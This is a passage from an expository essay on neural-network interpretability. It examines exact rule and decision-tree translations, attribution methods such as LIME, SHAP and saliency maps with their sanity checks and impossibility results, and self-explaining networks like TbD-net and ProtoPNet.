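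Castro and his co-authors conceded that an exact description of a network offers the "same comprehension but with other words". Mantas and colleagues explained the reasoning four years later. They began with a principle of Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, that the more complex a system is, the less precisely anyone can analyse it. A researcher who wants to explain a network can accept a simpler, less accurate description, as in approximate extraction, or keep all the accuracy and all the complexity. This is difficult to reconcile with the promise of 1997, because if the new words bring no new comprehension, a network that was a black box before the translation is still one afterwards.

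### Fewer rules and longer conditions

The theorem did at least suggest a research programme. If one exact translation is unreadable, another might be better. Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, proved that a standard network is equivalent to a different system, which they called the all-permutations fuzzy rule base. It has a rule for every combination of high and low hidden units. For the exclusive-or network, the principle gives four rules:

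| First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Number in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | −0.5 |
| High | Low | 0.6 |
| Low | High | −2.0 |
| High | High | −0.9 |

Each number is the output sum that would result if each hidden unit were fully on or fully off. The network's actual output sum is the average of the four, weighted by the degree to which each combination holds. When only the first input is on, for example, the hidden units give 0.982 and 0.047. The second rule has a weight of 0.936, and the average comes to 0.51, the same as the network's output sum.

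The translation is fairly good for this network. Only the second rule has a positive number, so the answer is 1 when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. A reader who knows what the two units stand for has the explanation. But the number of rules doubles with each added hidden unit, so a network with twenty hidden units, half as many as in some of the networks Craven and Shavlik used, would need more than a million rules.

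Kolman and Margaliot treated their theorem as a starting point for extracting knowledge from networks. In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (2007), they began by calling the black-box character of networks a major drawback, and added that even a network that performs well is very difficult to understand. They had made the same complaint in a 2005 conference paper with the same title, published in the same year as the "white boxes" paper. In both, they applied the equivalence to a network that recognises the digits on an LED display, and reported a symbolic and comprehensible description of what it had learned. LED digits are a favourable case because each input is a bar that is either on or off.

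Mantas and colleagues also began by calling networks black boxes, nine years after the paper that promised to end the practice. One of them had worked on the 2002 fix. They complained that the existing exact translations were too complicated to understand and proposed one with only two rules. The table compares the three systems for a network with n inputs, m hidden units and a single output.

| Exact translation | Rules | Conditions in all | With 8 inputs and 2 hidden units | With 960 inputs and 4 hidden units |
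|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benítez and colleagues | m | m × n | 16 | 3,840 |
| Kolman and Margaliot | 2ᵐ | m × 2ᵐ | 8 | 64 |
| Mantas and colleagues | 2 | 2 × m | 4 | 8 |

The last column is the size of ALVINN, the driving network. ALVINN would have 3,840 conditions in the 1997 system, one for each connection between the camera picture and the hidden units.

The two-rule system shows that a small set of rules does not necessarily explain a network. Mantas and colleagues considered networks that answer yes when their final sum is positive and no otherwise. They first proved that any such network is equivalent to two rules, one for each answer, which restate this test. The rules are exact and short but useless, and Mantas and colleagues acknowledged that the rules did not make the network any easier to interpret. They then used the i-or formula to split the final sum into one condition for each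 hidden unit. Each condition concerns how similar the input is to the unit's weights, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers.

They tried this on the diabetes data that Kamruzzaman and Islam later used, which has eight measurements for each person. The network had two hidden units and classified 80.21% of the 192 test cases correctly. In the rule for diabetes, similarity to the first unit's weights must be larger than about −0.2. Two other conditions can offset this one: that similarity to the second unit's weights is smaller than about −0.18, and that −0.5 is approximately larger than 0. The last condition is the output unit's constant put into words, and it is false for every patient.

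These rules tell a reader nothing about diabetes without the two sets of weights, so Mantas and colleagues examined the weights. From the large weights on which the two hidden units differed, they concluded that the network associated diabetes with high glucose, high body mass index and a family history of the disease, and its absence with youth and high insulin. They judged this intuitively correct. It is a reasonable reading of a small network, but Pomerleau had read ALVINN's hidden units in much the same way without fuzzy logic. The rules' contribution was to show that the first unit counts towards diabetes and the second against it, which is also apparent from the signs of two output weights.

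The rules have few conditions because each condition refers to a whole list of weights. For a network of ALVINN's size, the eight conditions would refer to four lists of 960 numbers, so the reader would still have as many numbers to look at as in the network itself.

### What an exact translation is good for

The theorems are still useful, because an exact translation always gives the same answer as its network. Extracted rules, such as TREPAN's trees, can disagree with the network, and when they do, they don't explain its answer. Exactness also means that anything proved about the rules is true of the network, even for inputs nobody has tested.

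Rules can also be translated into a network. Kolman and Margaliot listed inserting knowledge into networks as one application of their result, and their book *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009) sets out the equivalence in both directions. An engineer who knows part of the solution can write it as fuzzy rules, convert the rules into weights, and train the network from there, so that it starts with the engineer's knowledge instead of random weights. This is useful whether or not anyone can read the finished network.

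In *The logic of neural networks*, Castro Peña and Trillas (1998) proved a related theorem, that multilayer networks are equivalent to weighted sums of statements in Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth also comes in degrees. (In this logic, "a or b" can be true to the degree a + b, up to a maximum of 1.) They argued that the result should allow researchers to apply the techniques of logic to networks. This would help specialists check what a network can and cannot do, but the argument doesn't address how to explain the network to the people who use it.

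Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, found the i-or connective interesting but thought the equivalence papers had missed a deeper connection, because they did not show why S-shaped functions such as the logistic matter so much. Duch's account starts from an ordinary rule with a sharp limit, such as a cinema's rule that customers must be 16 or over. The person at the door can only estimate a customer's age. If the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two years, a customer who looks 18 has a probability of about 0.84 of being 16 or over. Plotted against estimated age, this probability gives an S-shaped curve that a suitably stretched logistic function matches to within about 1%. A unit's output can then be read as the probability that a threshold rule is satisfied, given the uncertainty in the inputs.

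This is a better reading than "greater than approximately 137.5", because it leaves the rule sharp and gives the degree of truth a definite meaning. But the cinema example has only one input, while a unit with many inputs applies its threshold to a weighted sum of all of them. Duch was also sceptical about the wider programme. He wrote that fuzzy rules quickly become harder to understand as the set grows, and that large sets are often "as opaque as any black box".

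### Networks as decision trees

The claim returned in 2022 with decision trees in place of fuzzy rules. By then the most common hidden unit in deep networks was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) showed that any network of ReLUs, or of other units whose graphs are made of straight pieces, can be rewritten as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. This covers networks with many layers, including the convolutional networks used for images. Aytekin concluded that neural networks are "indeed interpretable by design" and that the black-box view is obsolete.

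The argument is short enough to follow on a small network. Let the hidden units be r₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and r₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the output be y = r₁ − 2r₂. For inputs of 0 or 1, this is another exclusive-or network. Each hidden unit is either off, in which case it gives 0, or on, in which case it gives its weighted sum. Asking which units are on therefore sorts every input into one of four groups, and within each group the network is a single formula without any max in it:

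| Is x₁ + x₂ > 0? | Is x₁ + x₂ > 1? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | x₁ + x₂ |
| Yes | Yes | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |
| No | Yes | Impossible |

The questions are the tests of a decision tree, and the rows are its leaves, where it gives an answer. The same method applies to a deeper network, layer by layer, because once the first layer's state is known, the sums in the second layer are also plain formulas in the inputs.

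Each test in this tree uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, whereas the decision trees known for being readable, such as C4.5's, test one input at a time. Its leaves also hold formulas instead of answers. It is readable only because the network has just two inputs and two hidden units.

The tree's size is the more obvious obstacle, since each additional unit can double the number of leaves. Aytekin pointed out that a first layer of 64 units alone leads to at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion, and called this "already intractable". For smooth activation functions such as the logistic, the tree would have to be infinitely wide, because their graphs have no straight pieces.

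Some of the branches can be removed because no input can reach them, like the impossible row in the table. One of Aytekin's examples is a small network that approximates y = x². Its tree has 16 leaves, and pruning reduces them to 5 without changing any output. But that network has only one input. With one input, a layer of 64 units can divide the line of input values into at most 65 pieces, so nearly all of the 2⁶⁴ combinations of on and off are impossible. With 64 or more inputs, all of them may be possible.

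Three years earlier, in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) had used the same relationship for the opposite purpose. They proved that a type of network built from ReLU units is equivalent to oblique decision trees, whose tests are weighted sums, and that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. They wanted good trees for predicting the properties of molecules, and trained them as networks because the networks are so much smaller. Their trees outperformed those from other methods of training oblique trees. Because the tree is so much larger than the network, it is unlikely to provide a short, exact description of the network, though some other form of description might.

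Accounting for one decision doesn't require the whole of Aytekin's tree, only one path from the top to a leaf. With 64 units, that path has 64 tests. A network of ALVINN's size built from ReLU units would need only four tests on any path before the final formula. But each test would check whether a weighted sum of 960 brightness values is above some number. The path would correctly account for the vehicle's swerve at the bridge without showing that grass had anything to do with it.

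In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) presented trees that look more like ordinary explanations. Their running example sorts landscapes into seven types, such as swamp, forest and savannah, by temperature, altitude and humidity. Their method runs one input through the network and works backwards from the output. It keeps a hidden unit only if the weighted value the unit sends forward is large enough to matter, and labels the unit with the input values that mattered to it. In deeper networks, it repeats this for each layer. This produces one path of statements such as "warm" and "flat", and the program merges the paths from many inputs into a tree.

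Seidel and Borghoff called such trees equivalent to the network, but in a weaker sense than the word had in 1997. Leaving out small contributions can change the answer. If a unit receives one contribution of 0.6 and eight of −0.1, its sum is −0.2, but someone who ignored the eight small ones would get 0.6 and conclude that the unit was on. The tree is also built only from the inputs that someone chose to run, whereas a proof of equivalence covers all possible inputs. The method is therefore a form of approximate extraction, and its fidelity has to be measured. Seidel and Borghoff supported it with worked examples and a prototype that can read networks made with Keras, a widely used programming library. They concluded from these that the black-box character of networks "can be broken down".

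## The claim that it is enough to show which inputs mattered

Rule extraction and exact translation both aim to describe everything a network does, but for a large network the description tends to be either inaccurate or too long to read. Many people need an explanation of only one output, such as a doctor who wants to know what drove a diagnosis or a loan officer assessing an applicant. Attribution methods serve them by scoring each input's contribution to that output.

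Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the case for this in *Why Should I Trust You?* with the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can judge whether these reasons are sensible without knowing anything about the model. The argument depends on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it lists the inputs that actually produced the prediction. A list of plausible symptoms that the model never used would mislead the doctor.

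### Early scores from weights

Researchers were scoring inputs long before deep networks. The simplest method, sensitivity analysis, is to change one input a little, hold the others fixed and record how much the output changes. (Pomerleau used the same name for his study of ALVINN's hidden units.) Other methods use only the weights, including a popular one that David Garson proposed in 1991. For each hidden unit, Garson's method calculates each input's share of the incoming weight, ignoring signs. It then averages each input's shares over all the hidden units.

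In the exclusive-or network whose hidden units stand for "at least one" and "both", a simplified version of Garson's formula that leaves out the weights to the output gives the first input 50.5% and the second 49.5%, which seems right. But changing the weight from the second hidden unit to the output from −1.5 to −0.1 makes the network compute plain "at least one", and the scores stay exactly the same. Garson's full formula includes the weights to the output, but they cancel when there is only one output. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* used the simplified version to rank the inputs of its own network.

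In *Illuminating the "black box"* (2002), the ecologists Olden and Jackson addressed a different weakness. A score means little unless you know how large a score could arise by chance. They repeatedly shuffled the outcomes in the training data and retrained the network, which showed what scores it produces when there is nothing to learn. Researchers could then discard connections whose scores were no larger than chance would produce.

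*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested methods on simulated data, where the true importance of each input is known in advance. The method that did best multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products, keeping their signs. For the exclusive-or network, it gives scores of −0.17 and 0.09, which are close to zero because the paths through the two hidden units nearly cancel. The network's only two inputs therefore both look unimportant. A single score for each input works well if the input always pushes the output the same way, but in exclusive-or the direction depends on the other input.

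### Saliency maps

Scoring one output at a time avoids that difficulty, because the other inputs then have definite values. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of a picture at a time and recorded how the network's classification changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman found a faster method that needs only one extra calculation per picture.

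Their network gave a picture a score for each of 1,000 classes, such as types of dog. If the dog score were a weighted sum of the brightness values, the size of each weight would show how much that point mattered. A deep network is far more complicated than a weighted sum, but close to any particular picture it behaves almost like one, just as a short piece of a curve is almost straight. The weights of this local approximation are the slopes, or gradient, of the score:

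w = ∂S/∂I

Here S is the score for the class and I is the picture. Backpropagation, normally used to adjust a network's weights, can calculate all these slopes in one pass while the weights stay fixed. Simonyan and his co-authors ignored the signs, kept the largest of the three colour values for each point and displayed the result as an image, called a saliency map. Bright areas show where a small change would affect the score most.

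The maps often picked out the right object. Simonyan and his co-authors used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, although their network had learned only from labels for whole pictures. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry the year before, which used a method trained for the task. So the maps contain information about where objects are, but this doesn't establish what the network relied on. A map that outlines a dog will look convincing whether or not the network used the whole dog.

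Slopes also fail when a score has already reached its maximum, because small changes then make no difference and every slope is zero, even for the inputs that raised the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method called Integrated Gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline, such as an all-black picture, and moves in a straight line to the actual picture. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

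### LIME's local fit

Ribeiro and his co-authors called their method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Like TREPAN, it only requires running the model and recording its outputs, but it describes the model's behaviour near one input instead of across all inputs.

To explain how a program classified a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and runs the program on each. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few words, often six or ten, that predicts the program's answers. Copies that resemble the original count for more. If f(z) is the program's output for copy z and g(z) is the prediction of the weighted sum, LIME chooses the weights that minimise

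Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades. For pictures, LIME greys out patches of similar points instead of deleting words.

When Ribeiro and his co-authors tried LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any document, it found over 90% of the words that mattered. LIME also showed that a program for sorting online posts into Christianity and atheism relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program was right about 94% of the test posts, but only 57.3% of the time on ordinary websites about religion. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the websites.

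This is the same kind of fault as ALVINN's reliance on grass. In another demonstration, Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. There is a strong case for using attribution to find mistakes like these.

Ribeiro and his co-authors also acknowledged LIME's limits. A program might label sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no list of patches could express that reason, because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will describe it well, although LIME can measure how poor the fit is. The explanation can also change when LIME uses a different batch of random copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users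 not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

### SHAP, and two functions it cannot tell apart

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) tried to settle which scores are right. They pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a base value plus a score for each input. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley had published a solution to a similar problem in game theory, how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee applied his solution to inputs and called the result SHAP.

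Imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time and noting how much the output changes when input i arrives. The change may depend on which inputs are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. If there are M inputs and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known, the score for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

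where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of this form, only the Shapley scores have three desirable properties. The scores and the base value add up to the output. An absent input scores zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's score cannot fall. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so calculating the scores exactly takes too long when there are many inputs. SHAP software therefore estimates them from a sample of combinations.

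The theorem picks out one set of scores, but it doesn't show that any set of scores is a good explanation. Suppose two banks consider only whether an applicant has a good salary (x₁) and a good credit history (x₂), each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no. One bank requires both and the other accepts either. An applicant has both, and the baseline is someone with neither. There are two possible orders, so each has a weight of one half:

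φ₁ = ½[v(x₁ alone) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(x₂ alone)]

At the bank that requires both, salary changes the result by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. At the bank that accepts either, salary changes the result by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Credit history also scores ½ at both banks. The applicant would therefore receive the same explanation from each, although losing the salary would lead to a refusal only at the bank that requires both.

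The scores are more misleading for exclusive-or. When both inputs are 1, each input raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both scores are zero even though changing either input would change the output.

Other methods can be compared on the same functions once the functions are extended to values between 0 and 1. ReLU units can compute "and" as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), "or" as min(1, x₁ + x₂), and exclusive-or as "or" minus "and". The table gives each input's score when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0.

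| Function | Slopes | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Or | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Exclusive-or | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The slopes distinguish all three functions because they measure what a small change would do. SHAP and Integrated Gradients instead divide the difference between the output and the baseline's output among the inputs, and that difference is 1 for both "and" and "or". LIME gives each input a score of one half for both functions if all four combinations of inputs count equally, but its scores approach the slopes as the neighbourhood narrows. All these scores are calculated correctly, but a reader could mistake a share of the credit for a prediction of what would happen if the input changed.

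### Maps that survive the loss of the network

Few people can tell by looking at a saliency map whether it is faithful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a widely used image network, with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back in 17 steps until no learned weights were left. After each step they drew the maps again and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

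Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the slopes at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop hardly changed. This method calculates slopes but sets the negative ones to zero on the way back through each ReLU unit, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backprop, also failed.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies the slopes by the picture (or its difference from the baseline), and even random numbers multiplied by a picture of a bird look something like a bird.

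In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, much as Olden and Jackson had shuffled outcomes, and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet Guided Backprop's map of a handwritten 0 still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a neural network. A map that looks the same whatever the weights are would not help someone find a fault like ALVINN's.

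Defenders of the failed methods replied that the test could be at fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and the correct map would be similar for both. They designed tasks with a known, distinctive correct map. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. Both it and plain gradients passed the modified test. Yona and Greenfeld still agreed that a useful map must depend on the model, but they concluded that the test is too weak to choose between methods and that researchers should compare methods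 on particular tasks.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise score very well on these checks, since two unrelated patterns of noise have little in common. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers still determine which parts of the picture the network can respond to. When they covered parts of pictures with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

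These replies show that nobody should rank methods by this test alone. They do less to explain why, at least for ordinary pictures, Guided Backprop's maps look the same when every layer is random. By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave the slopes unmodified, including a version of SHAP, produce maps that change when the weights are randomised. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a method designed to pass. Researchers still use the test, for example to check the maps of a new image model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But noise can also pass, so passing rules out only one kind of error.

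### Different methods, different reasons

A user who applies several respectable methods to the same output may get several different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about this for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. One described a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against it.

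Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. One network used only seven inputs to predict whether criminal defendants were at high or low risk of reoffending, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words.

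For pictures, how closely the methods agreed depended on the size of the pieces they scored. LIME and SHAP scored whole patches, and their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over noisy copies of a picture, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Two methods can disagree without either being broken, because they may measure different things, as the table of "and" and "or" shows. But a loan officer who gets two contradictory lists needs to know which one bears on the decision, and most practitioners had no good way of telling. Krishna and colleagues asked people who work with such methods to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the answers, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

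Some researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement between explanation methods. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores explaining text summaries one segment at a time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that different methods agree about it, with a setting for how much agreement to require. More agreement could reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and still mislead them, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do for exclusive-or.

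### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the trouble with "and" and "or" is very general. They considered someone who uses a score to find out how a model behaves near a particular case, for instance whether a higher credit score would help an applicant. Their main theorem has four premises:

- The scores are complete, so they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline.
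- The scores are linear. If a model merely adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to form functions out of straight pieces, as networks of ReLU units are.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the conditions on scores. Under these premises, no rule for interpreting an input's score can guarantee better results than guessing. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output is sensitive to an input. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting this when it is true, and specificity the probability of correctly dismissing it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

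specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss detects 50% of the sensitive cases and correctly dismisses 50% of the others. No rule that guarantees detecting 90% of the sensitive cases can also guarantee dismissing more than 10% of the others.

Two models with a single input show why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Over this range, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires the input's score to equal the difference between the outputs at the two ends, which is 1 for both models. But increasing the input a little would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. A flexible model can behave in any way near the actual input and make up the difference elsewhere between there and the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs.

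Bilodeau and colleagues were concerned about real decisions, and they cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. That doesn't follow, because an input can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the output, as the exclusive-or example shows.

The theorem concerns guarantees over every model of a given type, so the scores might still work on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, picked 20 cases and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the output actually changed. They then checked whether the scores predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and which inputs the output was sensitive to.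 SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, though not reliably, and every method was near chance on images. The image experiments treated each point as a separate input, which is a harsh test because most people who look at a saliency map care about regions.

The theorem also does not apply to plain slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these always give the right answer about sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommended running the model many times on altered inputs. With ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time without any false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this is not a general solution,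 but it shows that the information can be obtained when the question is specific enough.

### Better baselines and stated assumptions

Many defenders of attribution now accept that scores need a precise question, and choosing the baseline is a large part of making it precise. If a lender's model is a weighted sum and its inputs are independent, the SHAP score for salary is its weight times the difference between the applicant's salary and the average. An applicant who earns 40,000 has a positive score if the average is 35,000 for all applicants, but a negative one if the comparison is with successful applicants, who earn 50,000 on average. A refused applicant who wants to know how their salary compares with those of successful applicants should get the second score. In pictures, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives black points a score of zero, because they don't differ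 from the baseline, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, setting the baseline to each input's lowest value generally worked better than setting it to zero, but they saw no way to know the right choice in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveyed 105 works and concluded that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Sarpong and Commey traced many disagreements and failures to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for an input to be absent, which baseline to compare the case with, which path to follow from that baseline, which altered cases count as nearby, and how to pass credit back through a network's layers. They proposed a ten-item checklist so that studies would report such choices along with the scores. This would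 make results easier to interpret, but it gives up much of the original appeal, which was that the doctor with the flu patient would need only a list of symptoms. The doctor may now also need to know how the software defines the absence of a headache.

Recent work on language models increasingly tests attribution scores by changing the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a method that picks out the sentences in a prompt that led to a given sentence in the answer. The researchers checked whether the answer survived when the model was given only the chosen sentences, and whether it disappeared when those sentences were removed. The second check is imperfect because a language model can often produce much the same answer from what it learned in training.

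*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of testing to define faithfulness. Scores are faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the inputs, and if the model's training prepared it for inputs altered in that way. The second condition is a serious problem for methods that delete words or grey out patches of an image. A network that has never seen a photograph with grey patches may respond strangely to them, and its response then reveals little about how it handles ordinary photographs.

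Researchers have also begun to score the internal features of language models instead of the input words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a test on 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The researchers changed each feature and compared the effect with the feature's SHAP score. The scores predicted the size of the effect moderately well (correlation 0.256) but not its direction (−0.054). The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction much better (0.410). A user could therefore treat a high SHAP score as a hint about which features to examine, but would have to change a feature to find out which way it pushes the output.

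## The claim that a network can be made to explain itself

Attribution scores come from a separate procedure run after training, so they can misrepresent how the network reached its output. In the late 2010s several groups tried to remove this risk by designing networks that calculate their answers from an explanation, so that the explanation could not be made up afterwards. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that post-hoc visualisations do not show how a network makes its decisions, whereas their own network uses its explanations while it classifies a picture.

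This is a good argument, but it only guarantees that the explanation played a part in the calculation. A reader could still misunderstand what the explanation stood for there, and the calculation could use information the explanation leaves out.

### TbD-net and its chain of masks

*Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) presented TbD-net, a network from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that answers questions about pictures. A language program first translates the question into a chain of simple operations. For "What color is the large metal cube?" the chain is to find the large things, then the metal ones among them, then the cubes among those, and then report the colour.

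A small network, called a module, carries out each operation. Most modules produce a mask, which is a grid of values between 0 and 1 covering the picture. The next module multiplies its picture data by the mask, which removes anything marked 0 from the calculation. A few operations, such as combining two masks, need no training. For "and", the program takes the smaller value at each point, and for "or" it takes the larger. Anyone can display the masks as heat maps and follow the steps. Some earlier networks also had masks but could learn not to use them, which TbD-net's design prevents.

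The pictures came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with 700,000 training questions about 70,000 pictures. TbD-net answered 98.7% of the test questions correctly. Two earlier modular networks with visible masks had scored 72.1% and 88.8%, a less transparent one 96.9%, and people 92.6%.

The masks were less precise than these results suggest. Mascharka and colleagues measured how often the centre of a highlighted region lay on an object the module was supposed to pick out. In the first version, precision was only 0.41, mainly because the masks also highlighted empty background, which later modules could ignore. The network could therefore answer nearly every question correctly with masks that would confuse a viewer. A penalty on unnecessary highlighting raised precision to 0.90 but lowered accuracy slightly, to 98.5%. The masks also showed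 that the network had trouble separating objects that were close together. A finer grid fixed this, bringing precision to 0.98 and accuracy to 99.1%.

Press reports made larger claims. The Next Web's *MIT taught a neural network how to show its work* (2018) described the network as "capable of explaining its reasoning" and called it the gold standard for AI that people can understand and trust. The World Economic Forum's *This AI thinks like you to solve problems* said the model "visually renders its thought process". The text of Christian's *This Advanced Neural Network Can Explain Its Thought Process (Finally)* was more cautious than its headline and attributed the claim to the researchers.

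None of these articles mentions a test in the paper that shows the limits of the masks. Mascharka and colleagues trained a version of TbD-net on scenes where every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. When they swapped the two sets of colours, the network's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%, and its accuracy at identifying shapes fell from 90% to 22%. The module for cubes missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder, so it had evidently learned to recognise cubes partly by their colour. The masks reveal this error when the network is shown a cyan cube, but on familiar scenes a module that recognises shape and one that relies on colour would produce the same mask, because a mask shows where a module found something but not how it recognised it.

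The last steps have no masks. The modules that read off a colour or compare two objects instead produce large blocks of numbers that Mascharka and colleagues conceded are hard to visualise. They did not consider this a problem, since no region of a picture corresponds to an idea like "what shape".

### Prototype networks

Chen and colleagues designed a network, ProtoPNet, that produces a different kind of explanation. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training pictures, much as a birdwatcher might say that a wing looks like a typical sparrow's wing.

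An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of at least 128 numbers that describes one patch. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. It calculates the distance d between a prototype and every cell, and converts this into a similarity score:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

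Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. ProtoPNet keeps the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

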